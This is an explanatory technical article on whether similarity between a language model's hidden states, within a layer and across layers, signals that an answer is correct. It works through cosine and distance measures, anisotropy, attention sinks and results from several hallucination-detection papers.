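# Similarity of hidden representations within and across layers as a signal of language model reliability

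## Hidden states, coherence and correctness

A language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. The model represents each piece as a long list of numbers, which it revises many times before making a prediction. Several research groups have measured how similar these lists are, hoping that high or low similarity will identify the answers a user can rely on. They want to solve the problem of hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported, though many of the papers use the word for any wrong answer.

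Studies have linked high similarity to both wrong and right answers. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, found that hidden states within a layer tended to be closer together for wrong answers, which would make high similarity a warning sign. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, found that hidden states changed direction less from one layer to the next for right answers, which would make high similarity a good sign. Both findings can be true because they involve different comparisons, and much of the confusion in the field comes from discussing "similarity" without specifying what is being compared.

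### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers (*d* is several thousand in larger models). The vectors then pass through *L* layers. The vector for token *t* after layer *ℓ* is the token's hidden state at that layer, written $h_t^{(\ell)}$.

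Each layer makes two changes to every vector. Attention brings in information from the current token and the tokens before it, never from later ones. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector on its own. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for judging a model's uncertainty, write the step as a sum, which in simplified form is

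$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The term $h_t^{(\ell-1)}$ on the right is the residual connection, through which the layer keeps its input and adds an update to it. This is why researchers often call the sequence of vectors the "residual stream", a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains in the same way. A token's hidden states at neighbouring layers are therefore sums of mostly the same terms.

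After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix, which yields one number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for each new token.

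### The grid of layers and tokens

One answer therefore produces a grid of vectors, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Here is an invented example for the words "capital is Sydney", in a model with three layers and two numbers per vector.

| | "capital" | "is" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Layer 2 | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Layer 3 | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |

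Within-layer (or "intra-layer") similarity is how alike the vectors of different tokens are at the same depth, compared along a row. Between-layer (or "inter-layer") similarity is how alike the vectors of the same token are at different depths, compared down a column.

Two formulas do most of the work in either direction. Cosine similarity looks only at the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

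where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of the vector. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (same direction). Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

In the bottom row, "capital" and "is" have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96 and are 1.4 apart, while "capital" and "Sydney" have a cosine of 0.60 and are 4.5 apart. In the "Sydney" column, the hidden states at layers 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.60 and are 4 apart, because layer 2 added the update (0, 4) to the vector it received. The distance between a token's hidden states at adjacent layers is the size of the update.

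Distance and cosine similarity can disagree. Doubling the vector (4, 3) to (8, 6) leaves the cosine between the old and new versions at 1, but the two are 5 apart. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues found that correct answers moved farther from layer to layer (relative to the gap between the first and last states) than incorrect ones, but turned through smaller angles. The layers of a correct answer were therefore less alike by distance but more alike by cosine. A raw cosine also needs a baseline, because hidden states tend to share a common direction (anisotropy), which raises the cosine even between unrelated tokens.

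Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a twenty-token answer produces 1,600 hidden states, each containing thousands of numbers, and every detection method has to select which ones to use. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) starts with all of them and compresses them. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares twenty detection methods, including six of its own that use four upper layers and average the hidden states of the answer's tokens within each layer. Wang and colleagues average over the tokens in every layer and then compare the averages, so their between-layer comparison concerns the answer as a whole. Ding and colleagues object that this treats all tokens equally even though they play different roles, so their between-layer score averages only the tokens that receive the most attention. The choice of layer also matters. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination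 Detection* (2026) cites recent studies that found stronger signs of hallucination in intermediate layers than in the final one.

### Four properties that papers often merge

A model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" might answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest city." This text is coherent because it is grammatical, addresses the question and contains no contradictions. The hidden state of "Sydney" might also be stable, barely changing over the last ten layers, and the model might be confident, giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 when it chose the token. The answer would still be wrong, because the capital is Canberra.

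Now suppose the model instead answers "Canberra" with probability 0.4, with "Sydney" just behind at 0.35, and the hidden state keeps changing until the last layer. This answer is coherent and correct, but it lacks stability and confidence.

Each property requires different evidence. A reader can judge coherence from the text alone. Stability is measured from the grid of hidden states. Confidence is usually computed from the output probabilities, and its simplest version, as *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes it, is the probability that the model assigns to an answer token. Only correctness has to be checked against something outside the model, either the facts or a reference solution. Liang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between uncertainty, which they define as the spread in a model's internal or output state, and confidence, which they define as the model's estimate that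 its prediction is right. Of the two, only confidence has a true value to check it against.

Even correctness depends on the rule used to grade the answers. A strict enough rule would mark "10 cents" wrong when the reference is "$0.10". Ding et al. and Wang et al. both use exact match with the reference, while *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* labels an answer by whether its similarity to the reference passes a threshold.

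The four properties tend to occur together, which is the only reason a score built on one of them can predict another. *HACK* (2025) reports that correct answers were more often high in certainty than hallucinations were at every threshold tried, although many correct answers had low certainty. Stability and confidence can also differ. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics question put to a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, which would look like certainty to anyone checking only for agreement, but its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example does not show how often such mismatches occur.

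### How researchers grade a score

To test a score, researchers compute it for answers they have already marked right or wrong. The standard summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The answers at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than both wrong ones, while the answer at 0.4 scores higher than only the one at 0.3. The correct answer therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

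One of the two scores that Wang and colleagues propose reached an AUROC of 0.84 on mathematics problems with Qwen2-72B, but only 0.38 with Qwen1.5-7B, a smaller and older model. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones, so a high score with the smaller model suggested an error.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right. Liang and colleagues counted 146 papers that test uncertainty methods against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures. Most of this literature therefore shows how well a method ranks answers, and much less of it shows whether the scores can be used as probabilities.

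Many results tables report two other measures alongside AUROC. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) as the cut-off is lowered and recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted) rises to 100%. FPR95 is the share of wrong answers accepted when the cut-off is low enough to accept 95% of the correct ones, so a lower FPR95 is better. In the example with five answers, the cut-off would have to drop to 0.4 to accept all three correct ones. One of the two wrong answers would then be accepted too, giving an FPR95 of 50%.

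AUPR can be high even for a weak score when most answers are correct. Ding and colleagues report that a plain confidence measure for Llama3.1-8B on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, had an AUPR of 0.93 but an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. FPR95 tends to make a score look worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their own score reached an AUROC of 0.62 with Llama2-7B, but its FPR95 was 91%, so keeping 95% of the right answers would also keep 91% of the wrong ones. AUROC is the safest of the three for comparing results across tasks because, as Wang and colleagues note, it is insensitive to the ratio of correct to wrong answers.

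### Fixed formulas and trained probes

There are two ways to get from the grid to a score. A training-free score applies a fixed formula to the hidden states, such as an average distance. A probe is a small classifier that learns from examples labelled correct or incorrect. The simplest kind, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as a baseline, takes the hidden state *u* from one cell of the grid and computes

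$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top u)$$

Here *w* is a list of learned weights, one per entry of *u*, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the answer is a hallucination. *HARP* (2025) gives an example in which a trained detector scored the claim that the capital of the United States is Shanghai. The token "Shanghai" received a hallucination score of 0.73, while every token of the correct answer scored below 0.01.

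Most hidden-state methods use probes. Of the 41 methods in their survey, Liang and colleagues place 34 in the group that fits a model to labels or scores taken from the output. A common criticism, repeated by Ding and colleagues, is that such classifiers need labelled data and can struggle with new kinds of question or error. Training-free scores avoid the fitting but still depend partly on labels. Wang and colleagues compared answers already marked correct and incorrect before deciding whether each part of their formula should raise or lower the score, and a user still has to choose a cut-off. If the relationship with correctness reverses in another model, as it seems to have done with Qwen1.5-7B, a user cannot detect this from the formula alone.

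### What a single pass offers and requires

The main advantage of an internal score is that it requires little extra computation. A popular alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answers agree, but ten samples take roughly ten times the computation of one. Another is to check the answer against an outside source or a second model, which requires more resources and introduces its own errors. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) give these two problems as the reason for their method in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*. The model already produces hidden states when it writes an answer once. If only the text was saved, a single pass over the prompt and the response recovers them, which is how *PARALLAX* obtains its data. Calculating the score from the hidden states then takes very little time compared with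 running the model, on the order of milliseconds according to Wang and colleagues.

The output probabilities are computed from the last hidden state, so the hidden state must contain at least as much information as they do. The measured gain from using hidden states has so far been modest. Liang and colleagues trained probes on growing sets of features for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, features drawn from twenty sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.871, adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.908. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the same steps went from 0.796 to 0.803 to 0.807. Because the hidden states were added to the sample features, the experiment does not show how well they would do alone, but it gives little reason to expect that they hold much additional evidence. A stronger argument for using hidden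 states is that they require less compute than sampling.

The approach requires access to the model's activations, the numbers computed inside it as it runs. Anyone running an open model has this access, unlike customers who receive only text from a company's servers. Ding and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that only the companies that run closed models such as GPT-4 can use it on those models.

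## What similarity between hidden states measures

The idea that nearby vectors have similar meanings comes from older programs such as Word2Vec and GloVe, which gave each word one fixed vector. The cosine between two words' vectors roughly matched human ratings of how similar the words were. A transformer's hidden states also depend on the surrounding text and on the layer, which makes their cosines much harder to interpret.

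### A shared direction raises every cosine

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the hidden states of three models: GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right like today's chatbots; BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions; and ELMo, an older design that is not a transformer. One of his measures was self-similarity, the average cosine between the hidden states of the same word *w* in *n* different contexts:

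$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos\big(h_j^{(\ell)},h_k^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h_j^{(\ell)}$ is the word's hidden state at layer *ℓ* in context *j*. A layer that ignored context would give a self-similarity of 1. Another measure was intra-sentence similarity, the average cosine between each of a sentence's *n* words and the mean of their vectors, $\bar h^{(\ell)}$:

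$$\text{IntraSim}_\ell(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\cos\big(\bar h^{(\ell)},h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

This is a form of within-layer similarity. Neither measure means much without a baseline, because of anisotropy. In GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words have a cosine of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's hidden states in different contexts are less alike than those of two random words.

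Ethayarajh therefore estimated the average cosine between random words at each layer and subtracted it from both measures. After this correction, intra-sentence similarity stayed above 0.20 in all but one layer of ELMo and BERT, but it was close to 0 in most layers of GPT-2, where words in the same sentence were about as similar as random words. Reliability studies mostly use left-to-right models like GPT-2, so a high raw cosine between an answer's tokens may reflect a direction that the model's hidden states share rather than anything specific to the answer.

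### Subtracting the mean

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101 ≈ 0.99 because they share a large first entry. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0.5, 0.5), removes that entry and leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

The result is so extreme because subtracting the mean of two different vectors from each of them makes them opposites. For *n* vectors with equal norms after centring, the average cosine between pairs is always −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tokens and −0.05 for twenty-one. If an answer's token vectors were centred on their own mean, the cosine score would depend mostly on the number of tokens, so the mean has to come from a larger reference set.

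In *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, Du (2026) used all the prompts in an experiment as the reference set. After subtracting their mean, Du measured each prompt's cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from the average of the answerable prompts of the same type. Du tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 50 pairs of mathematics questions, the distance separated the answerable version from one containing something undefined, such as "the largest prime", with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84. The distance did not differ significantly in ten pairs of factual questions, such as a pair about the currencies of Japan and Atlantis, though ten pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The score predicts whether a question has an answer, which is different from whether the model will answer it correctly.

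Centring makes a score depend on the reference set. Du centred the programming prompts separately and warns against comparing their distances directly with those of the other prompts.

Subtracting the mean vector before computing the cosine can change how the answers rank. Subtracting a baseline from the finished score, as Ethayarajh did, is a weaker correction because it lowers every answer's score at a given layer by the same amount, which leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. Euclidean distance needs no centring, because moving two points by the same amount doesn't change the distance between them.

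### A few dimensions can dominate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the shared direction often comes from only a few of a vector's entries, or dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they calculated how much each dimension contributed, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens in each of four models with 768-dimensional vectors. In layer 11 of XLNet, one dimension supplied 99.6% of the average cosine.

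A dimension with a large but constant value would raise every cosine without affecting which pairs were most alike. To test whether the dominant dimensions behaved this way, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining dimensions explained. The remaining dimensions explained only 5% after one was removed from layer 11 of BERT, and 23% after three were removed from the last layer of GPT-2. Euclidean distance also depended heavily on a few dimensions. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without the three most variable dimensions explained 0.2% of the variation in the full distances.

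The dimensions that dominated the similarity scores had much less effect on the models' predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the output probabilities, although the gap between their effects on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of the text, so a raw similarity score could mostly reflect punctuation and position.

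Centring does not fix a dominant dimension that also varies a lot. Suppose two centred vectors are (30, 1, −1) and (30, −1, 1), and the first dimension typically varies by 30 while the others vary by 1. The cosine is 0.996. Dividing each entry by its typical variation gives (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1), with a cosine of −0.33. This is standardisation:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension *i* over a reference set. Standardised cosines matched human ratings of word similarity better than raw ones in every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean alone did not help much in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections on word meaning, so their results do not show that a standardised score would catch more wrong answers.

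### The first token

Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the hidden states of tokens that came first in their texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. The first token is also unusual in newer models, where later tokens direct a large share of their attention to it even when it is only a start-of-text marker. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

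*OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) tracked the first token in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, using hidden states rescaled for input to the attention step. The sink appeared at layer 4 in Llama and layer 2 in Mistral. After that, the cosine between the first token's states in any two layers was close to 1 in Mistral, and in Llama it was still nearly 0.8 between distant layers. An ordinary token's state was similar in adjacent layers but changed considerably over many layers. Ordinary tokens also tended to become more similar to the first token with depth, although the cosines among ordinary tokens showed no consistent trend. Including the first token could therefore make within-layer similarity appear to rise with depth even when the other tokens were not becoming more alike.

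The first token behaves this way because a few entries in its hidden state are extremely large. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these "massive activations" persist through the middle layers because the residual connection carries them forward. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports an entry of 17,536 at the first token in layer 8 of Pythia-410M, compared with a maximum of 378 in a version of the model with a modified attention mechanism.

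Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token can make a whole layer look as if its vectors have collapsed onto a single line. Let *c* be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the summed squared lengths of the others. The share of the layer's total squared length that lies along its dominant direction is at least

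$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

where *α* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. If the first vector has length 1,000 and twenty others have length 10, then *c* is 500. The share is at least 99.8% even if all twenty are at right angles to the first.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by removing the feed-forward update that makes the first vector so long. They measured the spread across directions as an entropy, which is 0 when every vector lies on one line. With the update removed, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

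An extreme token also distorts dispersion, the spread of tokens around their average. In the example with twenty-one vectors, the first one shifts the mean by about 48, so the ordinary tokens are almost five times their own length away from it. A score that uses only answer tokens usually avoids this because the first token belongs to the prompt, but it doesn't if a researcher runs the answer through the model without the prompt. Shin and colleagues note that full stops and line breaks can also become sinks in some models, so looking for unusually long vectors is safer than dropping only the first position.

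### Neighbouring layers look alike by construction

Similarity between layers is high for a different reason, the residual connection. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the hidden state tends to grow as updates accumulate, so an update of the same size changes its direction less in later layers.

A simple calculation in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows how fast this growth could be. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the hidden state has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$ after *L* layers. Under the same assumption, its cosine with the next layer's hidden state is about

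$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}}$$

If each layer added an independent random vector of equal size, the cosine similarity between neighbouring hidden states would be about 0.71 after one layer, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after forty, so neighbouring states in later layers would look almost identical. Layers 10 and 40 would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, which fits the gradual change that Shin and colleagues saw in ordinary tokens.

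Updates in trained models follow patterns across layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, tested on ten school mathematics problems, Csordás and colleagues found that updates shrank sharply relative to the hidden state around the middle of the network and grew again in the last few layers. Many updates in the first half pointed partly against the existing hidden state, while those in the second half pointed partly along it. An update along the existing direction lengthens the vector without turning it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also reports that later updates become relatively smaller and more aligned with the hidden state, apart from larger ones in the final layers. A cosine of 0.98 between two late layers may therefore be normal for every answer, so it is informative only when compared with the cosines for other answers at the same depth.

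### Distance depends on vector length

If a layer adds (0, 2) to the hidden state (10, 0), the result, (10, 2), has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original and a Euclidean distance of 2 from it. If both vectors are five times larger, so that the layer adds (0, 10) to (50, 0), the cosine similarity is still 0.98 but the distance is 10.

A sum of distances across layers therefore gives more weight to layers with long vectors, which is a concern for scores that use Euclidean distance, such as D2HScore. Dividing each update by the length of the vector it changes would give 0.2 in both cases. Wang and colleagues instead divide the total by the distance between the first and last hidden states, which corrects for the overall size of the vectors but doesn't change the relative weight of each layer.

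Length should matter less within one layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that vector lengths varied little within each layer across seven models. If every vector in a layer had the same length *r*, the squared distance between any two would be

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2r^2\,(1-\cos(a,b))$$

Distance and cosine would then rank every pair of tokens in the same order.

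### Small changes can have large effects

Even a well-scaled cosine measures only the angle between two vectors, and a small change in angle can matter a great deal. Researchers who shrink models by deleting layers have often assumed that a layer can be removed if its output is very similar to its input. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Mistral, Pythia and OLMo in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. They scored each layer by the average of 1 minus the cosine between its input and output, then removed 28 middle layers of each model one at a time and measured accuracy on ten datasets.

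The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A perfect linear relationship would have given −1, because removing layers with larger scores would have reduced accuracy more. Cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because a random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time and many of the errors were small. The stronger evidence is that Hinostroza and colleagues classed 53.6% of all cases as substantial errors.

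Layer 16 of OLMo changed its input very little, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%. Later layers can amplify a small change until it alters the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues also proved that, for any score above zero, however small, it is possible to construct a transformer that answers every question correctly but gets every one wrong after losing the layer with that score.

The choice of measure also affected how well a model worked after layers were removed. Removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B lowered average accuracy on eight tests from 70.0% to 59.5% when the layers were chosen by cosine similarity, but only to 67.5% when they were chosen by measured accuracy. Using cosine similarity took about 9 minutes instead of 4.6 hours.

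Between-layer similarity could still separate right answers from wrong ones, since this experiment compared layers and a reliability score is used to compare answers. But the results undermine one explanation for why it might work, that when a hidden state changes little between layers, the model has no important processing left to do.

### Angles and next-token predictions

Similarity within a layer also means different things at different depths. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested whether tokens with similar hidden states lead to similar predictions. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, some about 15 tokens long and others 500 to 600. For each pair of passages, they measured the distance between the hidden states at a given layer and the difference between the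 model's next-token probabilities. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two measures.

For the full stops that ended the passages, both the angle and the Euclidean distance between hidden states matched differences in prediction more closely in deeper layers. The tokens three places before the full stop varied from passage to passage. Angles between their hidden states had no relationship with differences in prediction in early layers but a clear positive one in later layers. Euclidean distance had either no relationship or a negative one. Shuffling the words removed any consistent relationship between angle and prediction.

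This conflicts with the report that vector lengths barely vary within a layer. If lengths had been equal, angle and distance would have ranked the pairs identically, so lengths must have varied enough in these three models to change the order. A researcher should therefore measure lengths in the model under study before assuming that the choice between angle and distance doesn't matter.

Haim and McNamee then changed hidden states directly while the models answered questions such as which month comes four months after May. In roughly the last third of the layers, turning the final token's vector towards the average direction for another month shifted the models' preference towards that month. Changing only the vector's length had almost no effect at any layer.

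Late hidden states that point in similar directions tend to lead to similar next tokens, but the text they represent may differ in meaning or truth. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" could both be followed by a full stop, so the late hidden states at "Sydney" and "Canberra" might be close even though only the second sentence is true.

### Corrections for a sound score

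Before computing the output probabilities, the model normalises the last layer's hidden state by dividing the vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the raw vector would therefore leave the prediction essentially unchanged. If a program saved the last layer after this step and the earlier layers before it, the measured distance between the last two layers would be misleading. For example, normalisation alone would move the vector (30, 40) to about (0.85, 1.13), a distance of almost 49, without changing its direction.

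Normalisation usually also multiplies each dimension by a learned number, called a gain, which can change angles. A gain of 0.1 on the first dimension would turn (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), reducing their cosine from 0.99 to 0.5. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) reports that gains inside the network generally shrink the part of the hidden states that tokens share, relative to their differences, which can lower the cosine between unrelated tokens. Cosines from before and after normalisation are not comparable, so a score should be computed from hidden states at the same point in every layer.

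The researcher should first remove the first token and any other extreme vectors, because they would distort the mean and standard deviation. The researcher can then centre each layer by subtracting a mean computed from reference texts, and standardise it if a few dimensions still dominate. Distances between layers should also be divided by vector length.

An analysis can control for length and still use it as a signal. In Wang and colleagues' results, distance and angle showed opposite trends, so each may carry information about correctness. Reporting length and angle separately would show which one a result depends on.

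## Similarity between tokens within one layer

Within a layer, the hidden state of each token in an answer is a point in space, and the more similar the hidden states are, the closer together the points lie. Researchers have measured the spread of these points in several ways and have reached opposite conclusions about whether a wide spread suggests that the answer is reliable.

### The dispersion score

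The most direct measure comes from Ding and colleagues, who calculate it with three averages. They first average the hidden states of the answer's *T* tokens at layer *ℓ* to find the centre of the cloud:

$$c_\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t^{(\ell)}$$

They then take the Euclidean distance from each token to the centre and average these distances, which gives the layer's dispersion:

$$D_\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t^{(\ell)}-c_\ell\rVert$$

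The final score is the average of $D_\ell$ over all *L* layers.

In an invented example, two answers have four tokens each, and the layer represents each token as a vector of two numbers. Each answer's token vectors are centred at (5, 5).

| Token | Answer A | Distance to centre | Answer B | Distance to centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 9) | 5 | (6, 5) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 5 | (4, 5) | 1 |
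| 3 | (9, 2) | 5 | (5, 6) | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 8) | 5 | (5, 4) | 1 |

Answer A has a dispersion of 5 and answer B has a dispersion of 1. The average cosine between pairs of tokens is 0.74 in A and 0.99 in B, so the tokens are more similar to each other in the answer with less dispersion.

Ding and colleagues hypothesize that each token in a good answer contributes something different, so the hidden states should be varied, whereas those of a hallucinated answer are too uniform. They call this uniformity semantic collapse. To illustrate it, they plot one right and one wrong answer to GSM8K questions at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. The tokens of the right answer are widely spread, while those of the wrong answer form tight clusters.

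Dispersion is a raw Euclidean distance, so averaging it across layers gives more weight to layers with longer vectors, which are usually the later ones. If the next layer held the same pattern as answer A with vectors ten times as long, its dispersion would be 50 instead of 5, and it would account for almost all of the two-layer average of 27.5.

### How well dispersion separates answers

On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, dispersion was lower for wrong answers and had an AUROC of 0.74. Ding and colleagues normally add dispersion to a between-layer score, but they also tested it alone on four models. They don't name the dataset for this test, but the combined scores match their results for Belebele, a reading comprehension test. The table compares dispersion with the Belebele results for the entropy of the output probabilities (a standard measure of uncertainty) and for the best of the seven existing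 methods they tried on each model.

| Model | Dispersion alone | Output entropy | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Dispersion's AUROC of 0.96 was only slightly better than the 0.93 that output entropy reached on the same model, which DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Almost any method could easily detect this model's wrong answers. Dispersion was more useful for the two oldest models, where entropy did worse than guessing, but dispersion's AUROC was also low there. Dispersion beat the best existing method on three of the four models, by 0.01 to 0.04.

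The direction was the same in all four models, which supports the hypothesis. But semantic collapse may not be the cause, because any other factor that differs between right and wrong answers and affects the spread, such as the number of tokens, could produce the same result.

### The volume that tokens span

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, measured the cloud by its volume and found the opposite direction. They put the hidden states of all *m* tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix *H*. Two vectors span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and *m* vectors span the equivalent shape in *m* dimensions. The determinant of $H^\top H$ is the square of its volume. Their Hidden Score is the logarithm of this determinant divided by the number of tokens:

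$$\text{Hidden Score}=\frac{1}{m}\log\det(H^\top H)=\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i$$

The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of *H*, ordered from largest to smallest. They measure how far the vectors extend along each of *m* perpendicular directions.

In the bottom row of the earlier grid for "capital is Sydney", the tokens "capital" (4, 3) and "is" (3, 4) span an area of 7, which gives a Hidden Score of 1.95. The less similar pair "capital" (4, 3) and "Sydney" (0, 5) spans an area of 20 and scores 3.00. Similarity between tokens therefore lowers both the Hidden Score and dispersion.

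Sriramanan and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of hallucination. They reason that a model has learned many facts in training, so its hidden states should react to a false statement even when the model wrote it. They tested the score on FAVA-Annotation, a set of passages written by language models in which people marked the errors. A passage with any error counted as hallucinated. The AUROC, which here is the chance that a hallucinated passage scores higher than a clean one, was 0.58 with Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B and 0.57 with Llama-3-8B.

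On news summaries from RAGTruth, another annotated set, the volume of Llama-2-7B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.54 for summaries the model had written itself and 0.54 to 0.62 for those of four other models. On passages into which another model had deliberately inserted errors, the AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing. Volume was also a weaker signal than a similar score based on how much each token attends to itself, which reached 0.68 to 0.72 on FAVA-Annotation. These results are only weak evidence that hallucinated text has higher volume.

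### What the volume responds to

The Hidden Score includes the prompt as well as the answer. If the prompt has 200 tokens and the answer has 10, most of the score comes from the prompt. This matters little when comparing two answers to the same question, but it could easily hide the effect of an error when the questions differ.

An experiment by Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, supports this concern. They wrote correct answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a list, then made wrong versions by changing the number. They ran each question and answer through Llama 3.1 8B and calculated the Hidden Score at every layer. For the largest errors, the AUROC at the best layer was 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. When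 they pooled the three subjects, the AUROC was only 0.57, because the scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

In this experiment, a large volume was a much better sign that an answer was off-topic or incomplete than that it was false. Across the pooled subjects, the score identified answers to a different question with an AUROC of 0.94 and answers that stopped too early with an AUROC of 0.83. It failed on answers that repeated themselves with contradictory numbers, which scored lower than correct ones.

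Yeats and colleagues largely removed the difference between subjects by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, calculated the Hidden Score *f* of each copy, and expressed the original score in standard deviations from the copies' average:

$$f^*=\frac{f-\mu}{s}$$

Here *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores. A correct answer should have a smaller volume than its altered copies, while a wrong answer should have a volume similar to theirs. For the smallest errors in the pooled subjects, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96.

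This is strong evidence that the volume can contain information about correctness when the prompt and wording are held constant. But the task is much easier than checking an ordinary answer, because the token to change was known in advance and the copies included the right answer whenever the original was wrong by one of the six amounts. The method also needs six more runs through the model, so it loses part of the advantage of a single pass.

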